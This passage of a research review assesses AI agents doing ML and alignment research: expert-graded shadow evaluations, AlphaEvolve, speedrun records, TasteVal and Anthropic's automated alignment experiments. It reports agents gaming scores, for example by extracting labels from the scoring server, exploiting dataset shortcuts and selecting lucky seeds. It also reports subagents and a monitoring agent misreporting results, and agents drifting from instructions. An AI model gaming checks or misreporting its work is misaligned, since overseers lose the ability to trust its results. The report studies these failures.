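When nobody has rechecked the flagged cases, false alarms can also push the detected rate above the true one. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may both miss reward hacking and flag it where there is none. Prasad and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they tested only three kinds of shortcut, but the rate in ordinary research could still be below 57.1%, since tempting shortcuts may be less common there.

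Some cases require an expert to judge, even when the whole record is available. Li and colleagues report that METR saw some agents on the nanoGPT speedrun freeze parts of the model or stop training the moment it reached the target. METR needed help from the speedrun's maintainer to tell which of these gains were legitimate.

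## What experts found when they graded whole projects

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation, because an agent works on the same question as an existing study without seeing that study. They chose studies that were good enough to submit to a leading conference but still unpublished, so the agent couldn't have memorized the findings or looked them up. Each study's authors wrote the question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

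The team ran two of these evaluations in 2026, both on submissions to that year's NeurIPS. One question was about personas, a chatbot's stable patterns of behavior, such as formality or cheerfulness. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that makes use of how this type of model works and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when changes in the data are harmless.

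Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents. Each had a computer with open internet access, $3,000 of credit for the model and further credit for graphics processors. The team gave them five days, then added a sixth because both handed in papers that their own reviewing subagents rated "Weak Reject". The team also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked the agents to rewrite the papers, which were almost unreadable.

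### Two rejections

Each original study's lead author wrote the review. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN paper.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
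| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no internal signal would. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't help, but that doesn't rule out others.

The paper also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. Nguyen recognized it as either an existing method or part of another, depending on which of the paper's conflicting descriptions was correct. An ordinary conference reviewer could easily have taken it for a new idea. The alarm beat two established methods on artificial changes to the data, but the paper didn't repeat that comparison on real changes, where the alarm did much worse.

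The personas agent trained models toward five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Africa objected that the agent seemed to have picked these by hand and that the results didn't extend to ten traits. The agent also trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so a high score might not reflect any wider change in behavior. In its main result, the agent acknowledged that changing the weights worked no better than steering the model's internal activity as it runs, once both methods had the same capacity.

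Africa did find one result interesting. It concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect. Both graders were also impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

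### Honest work, badly judged

The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did.

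The team also read the agents' code and the raw record of their model calls, and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to improve the story. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case before the final draft. Both agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce their results. An audit that matched each reported number to the code could therefore have passed both papers without detecting their main weakness, which was poor research judgment.

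Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs and identified five recurring failures. One was a poor sense of how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The TabPFN agent, for instance, worked with real tables but introduced artificial changes to the data, and used naturally occurring changes only in a final set of experiments.

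The agents also lacked creativity when an experiment gave disappointing results. In an early test, the personas agent found that the traits it trained didn't carry over to other behaviors. Africa thought the agent failed to produce emergent misalignment largely because its training sets were small and homemade, so a stronger test might have given a different result. Instead of trying one, the agent made the negative result its finding and repeated the experiment on more and larger models.

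Neither agent started over when its whole approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but spent them on a paper about the negative result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving the agent no option to report failure.

Both agents also managed their resources badly. The personas agent used just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although they could check their spending at any time. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

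Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration, in line with the team's rules, but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The collaborators disagree about what caused these failures. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents failed to revise their early conclusions. The logs of what the agents did aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

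### Criticism the agents already had

AI reviewers had already raised many of the experts' objections. Each agent had a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside reviewing tools. The TabPFN agent's reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't show that nothing would work, which was also Nguyen's main criticism. The personas agent's reviewer called the traits hand-picked and the easiest possible case.

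The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but harder to read and no more useful. Africa complained that the hedging obscured what the agent had done, and the AI reviewer had complained about a 40-line block of it. The reviewers also mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When one lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical.

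The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI systems can recognize bad research better than they can produce good research, developers could use those verdicts to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewers were also too generous, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

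### A second model on the same question

To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. If the agent stopped early, a program had another copy of the model review the paper, then gave the agent the review and had it continue working.

This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It managed its budget differently but no better, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and had little left when it began testing its chosen method at a larger scale. Its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. But the agent did find and use a dataset with real changes, record its hypotheses in advance, and report a negative result honestly.

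The repeat makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or one piece of software. It is weaker evidence than the main runs because it covered only one of the two questions and the paper gives no expert score for it.

### Four projects, one paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an earlier case report by Dhruv Trehan and others at the research lab Lossfunk, describes agents that had much more trouble with engineering. Their system used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and evaluate research and Claude Code to run experiments and write papers. The team started from more than 135 published papers and chose four ideas to pursue, with help from AI reviewers and some of the papers' authors. Three of the four projects failed.

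The failed projects required the system to train complex models or coordinate several learning agents. In one, training kept timing out, and the system replaced the planned method with a much simpler standard one instead of fixing the cause. In another, it built the baseline incorrectly and, as a result, abandoned the idea it was supposed to test. It also went ahead with a comparison when its baseline performed 95% below published results, and described meaningless outputs, such as an error of exactly zero, as successful tests of a hypothesis.

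The project that succeeded involved only sampling a model's answers and analyzing them. It tested whether jailbreak attempts could be detected by asking a model the same thing several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. This didn't work, so the system investigated why. It found that models with strong safety training refuse in nearly identical words, and the method treats this consistency as a sign that the request is harmless. Better safety training can therefore make jailbreak attempts harder to detect with this method.

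Agents4Science accepted the resulting paper, one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions. The decision was borderline, though the paper passed a code audit. The team estimates that the work was 95% autonomous, but the remaining 5% included choosing the idea, guiding the system during the experiments and toning down exaggerated claims. Those tasks require much of the judgment that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

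Both this system and the TabPFN agent reached a negative result. The Lossfunk paper was more useful because it explained why a particular method fails, while the TabPFN paper made a general claim that its experiments couldn't support.

### Similar tests in other sciences

Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues, *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, in which experts compared AI-written papers with published studies. The experts hadn't written those studies, and the agents could in principle have found the published results.

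*Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, appears to summarize this study. None of the five systems matched the scope or depth of the original work, and results varied between runs of the same system. The experts also found severe hallucinations and overconfident conclusions.

Gulluoglu and colleagues tried three problems first with autonomous systems and then with people in charge and AI helping, a comparison the shadow evaluations lack. One task was to predict which patients with inflammatory diseases won't respond to treatment. A system called Kosmos worked on it for about eight hours and wrote a convincing report of several major discoveries. The researchers found that it had missed important datasets and had treated two nearly identical ones as independent, which makes a test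 on the second almost worthless.

They then prepared a dataset themselves and gave it to the systems. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a patient who responded to treatment above one who did not, and guessing gives 0.5. On groups of patients from studies left out of training, the human-led models averaged 0.61 to 0.63, Kosmos 0.51 and Claude Opus 4.8 about 0.45. The human-led result is modest, and the people who produced it also judged the AI runs. One autonomous system matched the human expert on another of the three problems, predicting the properties of possible drugs.

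### How much two papers can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that produced an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still fail twice in a row 49% of the time (0.7²). Nobody gave human researchers the same questions and six days for comparison, and the original studies took months and used far more computing power. But more time probably wouldn't have made these two papers acceptable, since the agents left much of their budget unspent and the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments.

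The graders may also have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approach and were coauthors of the evaluation. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent had missed the point of his own paper, though he said he would leave this out of a real review. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Kapoor and Narayanan want future evaluations to include people who disagree with them.

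But the main criticisms don't depend on the graders' preferences. A few failed attempts can't prove that a method is impossible, and the AI reviewers, who had no rival paper, raised many of the same objections. Outsiders can check the personas project because its records are public, but the team has withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the original study is still unpublished. Future evaluations could reduce bias by hiding who wrote each paper.

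Better software around the model might also improve the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of *Nature*'s news report on the study, cites an expert who thought tighter constraints on the agent would fix some of the problems. The team had already asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the setup after the pilot runs, with limited success. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single run.

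Newer models could also do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that running a test once shows only how models performed at the time, and that measuring progress requires repeating it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Later tests of other kinds suggest uneven progress. In October 2026, Owen and Bye found that agents still fell far short of a human-designed training method. In November, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reported that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. It also cites an analysis in which AI has overtaken human experts in experimental research taste, after doubling its ability every three months since December 2025.

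## Contributions that held up when checked

Some machine learning results found by AI have held up on new data, in daily use or in repeated runs. Most improve programs whose performance a computer can measure.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and selection. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that scores each new version. Google's Gemini models propose edits based on earlier versions and their scores. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program and bases the next round of edits on the promising ones.

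One task was to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a new formula for ranking the machines that could take a job, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give in full:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favors machines on which the job would use equal shares of both resources. A machine where the job needs 20% of each scores −2.4, while one where it needs 20% of the processor and 80% of the memory scores −5.25.

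AlphaEvolve developed the formula on a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team then tested it on recent workloads that the search had never used, and deployed it across all of Google's data centers. Measurements there agreed with the simulator and showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The formula ranks only machines that Google's software has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine too small for it.

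AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. Sakana AI's system produced its false speed-ups on kernels, but AlphaEvolve had much less room to go wrong because it could change only how the kernel divides a large multiplication into blocks. It couldn't change the calculation itself, so it couldn't save time by skipping work. The team gave AlphaEvolve half of the matrix sizes that engineers really use and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time.

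The claims about saved labor are less exact. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve reduced engineering time from several months to days, while the announcement gives the reduction as weeks to days.

In a third result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. This added less than it might have because, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, the software Google uses later in the design process had independently found the same improvement.

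Nobody outside Google can check the data center figures, but the company has a good reason to get them right, since a worse formula would cost it money every day. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its engineers now use AlphaEvolve regularly in chip design, and that it found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. METR (2026) cautions that contributions like AlphaEvolve's are hard to compare with human effort, and that developers mostly report successes.

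*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system, built outside Google on principles similar to AlphaEvolve's, that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine algorithm-design benchmarks. This makes it unlikely that AlphaEvolve's successes depended on something only Google has, though the benchmarks didn't measure the savings in Google's data centers.

### Records in the nanoGPT speedrun

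AI agents have helped set real records on the nanoGPT speedrun, though they have also often mistaken noise for progress there. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce 19 improvements that people had already made. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person, according to METR (2026), which judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. Competitors usually start from the previous record's code, so other people have probably built on these four records. They are therefore among the most likely cases of outsiders reusing a training method that AI helped to find.

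In spring 2026, the company Prime Intellect entered two agents in a newer version of the contest. Competitors try to reach a given validation loss in the fewest training steps, and they can change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights at each step), its settings and the starting weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990, and the one running on GPT-5.5 took 2,950.

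Claude wrote almost all of the agents' first set of instructions. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress, but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or to move it on from a method it had spent too long on. Opus also kept stopping to ask for directions, though it had been told not to wait for them. It found one of the main parts of its method, an optimizer variant called Contra-Muon, only because the team restarted it and it looked again at what other competitors had posted.

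Humans invented Contra-Muon and most of the other ingredients, and the agents combined and tuned them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

The contest rules require enough repeated runs to rule out a lucky seed, and Prime Intellect published its logs, scripts and settings so that others can rerun the work. The agents' own reports were less dependable. A monitoring agent running on Claude gave its rival's best result as 3,027 steps when the logs contained one of 2,949. It also falsely claimed that the rival hadn't repeated any runs in one phase.

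By August, people had claimed a new record of 2,600 steps, and Prime Intellect had run a larger and stricter experiment, reported in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It covered 153 runs with 18 models, none of which had internet access. The runs started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds, and a program it couldn't edit checked the average loss. The average had to be slightly below the official target, so a recipe that just missed the target would pass about one time in a thousand.

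Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These are the best of several attempts, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, so small differences between models mean little. An agent could also take the official test many times. If a recipe that just misses the target has a 0.1% chance of passing on each try, 100 tries give about a 10% chance of at least one false pass (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). False passes could account for a few steps, but not for Fable's 564-step reduction.

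Most of the models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully. In about 60 of 100 runs, the agent measured the noise instead of relying on the figure in its instructions, which Prime Intellect had set slightly too high. In 42, it also found that running the same code with the same seed gives slightly different results, because graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable. This second kind of noise is much smaller, so an agent that had found it could compare two recipes on one seed and detect finer differences without using more compute. The strongest agents also retried ideas that had failed earlier, in case they worked with the new recipe, and removed components that had stopped helping.

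No run produced a fundamentally new method. The recipes that worked were also for training one small model, and Prime Intellect doesn't claim that they would help with a large one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) is a case study of a single agent that ran about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. One early idea accounted for roughly 80% of the agent's gain on a small image test, and the agent rediscovered several well-known results. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute its caution mostly to the procedure they gave it, which kept a change only if the score rose. That procedure discards bold ideas that need several changes before they raise the score.

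### Choosing experiments better than experts

The speedrun tests programming skill and skill at deciding what to try together. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) try to measure only the second, which they call experimental research taste. They define it as how well a researcher, given a fixed problem, designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results.

They wrote eight new tasks in areas such as selecting training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist malicious prompts. They kept the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but the paper includes an example that they didn't use. In it, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score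 is how well that model predicts clean text in all nine languages.

The researcher, which is the person or model being tested, describes each experiment in words and writes no code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results without interpreting them. A second language model rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. The researcher sees a validation score for each submission, but the final score comes from hidden test data. Each attempt has 40 hours on one graphics processor and at most 120 hours in total.

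The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They then worked with the same coding agent and budget as the models, but without any other AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard. The models made six attempts per task.

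Jaffe and Sherburn compare two researchers by how much computing each needs to reach the same score, namely the final score of whichever did worse:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach the score ÷ model's hours to reach it

If a model takes 20 hours to reach the expert's final score after 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. The overall figure is a geometric mean across attempts and tasks.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, best expert = 1 (95% interval) |
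|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, but its final scores were only 14% higher. Progress slows as a run goes on, so a small lead in score can represent many hours of work. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

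The true uncertainty is larger than the table's intervals. They account for variation between tasks and between a model's attempts, but they treat the experts' results as fixed, although each task had only a few expert attempts. The 2.3 is also partly indirect, because comparing a model with the experts is not very informative once it passes their best score. The team therefore measured Opus 5.5 against the older Opus 5.0 and converted the result. However, the models were compared with the best expert attempt on each task, which is a higher standard than a typical expert would have met.

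The team also used a program running on Opus 5.5 to audit every attempt for cheating, and people confirmed the cases it flagged. The program found no reward hacking in the final submissions of the four strongest models. One of those models was Opus 5.5 itself, so the auditor may share blind spots with the models it checked.

Another language model classified 540 of the final submissions by originality and labeled none as having a truly new component. The experts' submissions didn't have one either, and 92% of them tuned or combined published methods. People and models seem to succeed in much the same way on problems like these.

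The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts the team read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Fable 5 and other strong models were more careful in the August speedrun, perhaps because its rules drew attention to noise and required eight runs for every claim.

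### Why the same models fail at longer projects

The agents that wrote the two rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues ran on Opus 4.8. The same model roughly matched the best experts' final scores on TasteVal, so TasteVal's use of newer models can't be the only reason the two results differ.

A better explanation is that TasteVal supplies most of what the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked. It gives the researcher a question, suitable data and a score that shows whether each experiment helped. It also forbids stopping before the budget runs out, whereas those agents left much of their budget unused. The agents had to decide for themselves which data would be convincing and when a result was good enough to publish, and the graders' main complaints were about those decisions.

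Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, a fall of about half is what one would expect if the models' performance depends heavily on having a clear score.

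Even that version gave the models a problem to solve, so TasteVal doesn't measure whether they can choose a worthwhile one. That ability is difficult to test because researchers disagree about which problems are worthwhile. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced researchers' choices between pairs of proposed AI safety studies, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those choices only 77% of the time.

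Nobody has published a shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5, so it is unclear whether its better experimental judgment carries over to a project without a score.

### Reports from AI companies

OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model, Luna, is evidence that the company uses its models for research. Luna exists, so some of Sol's work presumably went into a finished product. But OpenAI didn't say in the statement how many of Sol's suggestions failed or how much checking its researchers did. Kirgis and colleagues note that the models' 81-page system card, where OpenAI describes their capabilities and risks, doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

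Other reports measure how much work AI agents did. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Andrej Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days, but that count doesn't measure whether their conclusions were right.

A laboratory can also speed up while most of its AI's findings are false. If agents report 100 improvements to a training program, 16 of them might each make it 0.5% faster while the other 84 do nothing. Adopting all 100 would make training about 8% faster (1.005¹⁶ ≈ 1.08), even though 84 of the findings were false. More computing power or better work by people could produce the same speed-up without the agents.

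Similarly, late in Prime Intellect's first experiment, the agents removed components from Claude's recipe one at a time to see which were needed. Removing some of them improved the result by about 20 steps, so parts of a recipe already among the best had been making it worse.

Changes can also pass their tests without improving the product. In an audit of self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues cite a robotics project in which changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at its task. They also looked at 26 studies claiming that an AI system had become better at making improvements. Only four compared the earlier and later versions of the improvement procedure from the same starting point and with the same budget, which is necessary to tell a better procedure from a better starting point.

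### When a computer can check every step

Avoiding these problems would require a way to check results automatically, as is possible in mathematics. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that an AI agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then verify it.

Lean checks every step of a proof, so an invented step would fail, and nobody has to follow the proof to know that it is valid. This matters because some mathematicians complain that AI-generated proofs are too long and hard to follow. The number of attempts the agent discarded doesn't affect whether the final proof is valid. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, but that is a much smaller job than reading the proof.

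Google DeepMind argues that AI has made ideas easy to generate in most sciences while testing them remains slow and expensive, with mathematics and computer science as the usual exceptions. Machine learning is only partly an exception. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and anyone can confirm by algebra that it works for all such matrices. It also produced a 23% faster kernel, but Google measured that speed-up on particular chips and matrix sizes, and no proof guarantees it for others.

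### What the confirmed results have in common

In each confirmed machine learning result, people chose the problem and the measure of success. They also limited what the AI could change, leaving it few ways to inflate the score. The data center formula could only rank suitable machines, and the agents in the August speedrun couldn't change the random seeds or the program that checked their claims.

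The final tests generally used data or conditions that the search had not used. AlphaEvolve tested its formula on new workloads and its kernel on new matrix sizes, and TasteVal kept its test data hidden. The speedrun is weaker on this point because its agents could measure themselves against the target as often as they liked, though repeated runs on several seeds partly compensated for this.

The confirmed claims are also narrow. One is that a formula saves capacity in Google's data centers, and another is that a recipe trains one small model in fewer steps. Both came from searching among variations on known methods, and a mistake would have shown up as lost capacity or a failed rerun. People could confirm either result without accepting the AI's explanation of why it worked.

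## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Anthropic ran two experiments in 2026 that applied the same approach to alignment. In both, researchers picked a problem where a program could score every attempt, and teams of Claude agents worked on it for days. In the first, the agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In the second, they tried to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in other language models.

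### Weak-to-strong supervision

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of their answers. This could stop working once models do things that people can't reliably judge. Researchers can study the problem today by using a small, weak model in place of the human. The weak model labels examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. If the stronger model only learns to copy the labels, it will repeat the mistakes. But it may already be able to label the examples more accurately than the weak model, and methods for weak-to-strong supervision try to bring out that ability.

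The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) ÷ (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Each term is a test score, and the fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chatbot replies 60% of the time, and the strong model does so 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If a new method gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels, its PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

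### Nine agents and 800 hours

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described the first experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

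Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace, and they shared code and findings. They proposed methods, trained models and sent the models' predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Their best method scored 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

The agents had advantages in this comparison. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, had working code for the existing ones from the start and put in far more hours. The 0.97 is also probably too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set.

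In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents did much better when each started in a different direction, even a vague one such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. During development, the team also tried making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps from idea to full experiment. This worked worse than letting them choose their own steps, because they could no longer run a quick test before committing to a long one.

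### A method that estimates when the teacher is wrong

One method the agents found, with a PGR of 0.78, tries to identify which of the teacher's labels are reliable. Before any training, it prompts the strong model to choose the better reply, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and records how strongly the model prefers each reply. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example, based on the teacher's confidence, the consistency of the strong model's answers and whether the two models agree. It doesn't need correct labels, because it looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels.

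Bayes' rule then combines the two opinions. Suppose the strong model puts a 70% chance on reply A being better, but the teacher chose B. If the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better, the chance that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.54

The student therefore learns from this example that the two answers are almost equally likely, whereas ordinary training on the teacher's labels would have taught it that B was right. After training, the method replaces the strong model's first guesses with the student's predictions and repeats the estimate, doing two rounds of this.

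Wen and colleagues describe most of the discovered methods as simple and intuitive. One that scored 0.68 trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then more gently on all of them. The team could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

### Mixed results on other tasks

The team next tried two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, which were judging whether mathematics answers and code were correct. It allowed changes to the methods' settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method scored about half as much. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

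A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, showed no clear benefit. The score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking the model only for a one-word choice between A and B didn't draw out its preferences well enough, which left the method little basis for correcting labels.

The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* treats this trial as a major drawback. Both the report and Anthropic's summary describe the method tested as the agents' best, but the study identifies it as the Bayesian method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on Sonnet 4. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' discoveries work on large models, but one attempt with one method can't show that they fail there in general.

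### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues list four types of reward hacking, none of which they had predicted.

The agents found shortcuts in the datasets. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher and choose that answer. In code, an agent grouped the solutions by the language model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

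The agents also repeatedly selected lucky seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and selected again.

A third trick extracted correct labels from the scoring server. If an agent changes its answer to one test question and leaves the rest alone, a rise in PGR means the new answer is right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. With 1,000 test questions and a 20-point gap between teacher and fully supervised student, each corrected answer would add 0.005 to the PGR, so five would add at most 0.025. An agent with unlimited submissions could extract many more labels.

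On the code task, agents wrote tests for the solutions and ran them. This is a sensible way to check whether code works, but it used neither the teacher nor the student, so it provided no evidence about weak supervision.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Testing on harder or newer questions didn't expose the dataset shortcuts, because the same patterns held in those questions. The team used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to hack.

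The server needed the correct labels to compute PGR, and the agents used those scores to decide which methods to develop. People supervising a model smarter than themselves wouldn't have such labels. The experiment therefore shows that agents can search very effectively for a training method when a trustworthy score exists, but even an honest high score is weaker evidence that they found a way to supervise models without one.

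### Ten alignment failures

The August study used problems closer to those of deployed chatbots. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten alignment failures, each in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Anthropic had introduced A3, an agent for this kind of work, in March.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. A shared leaderboard let the agents build on one another's results.

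The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

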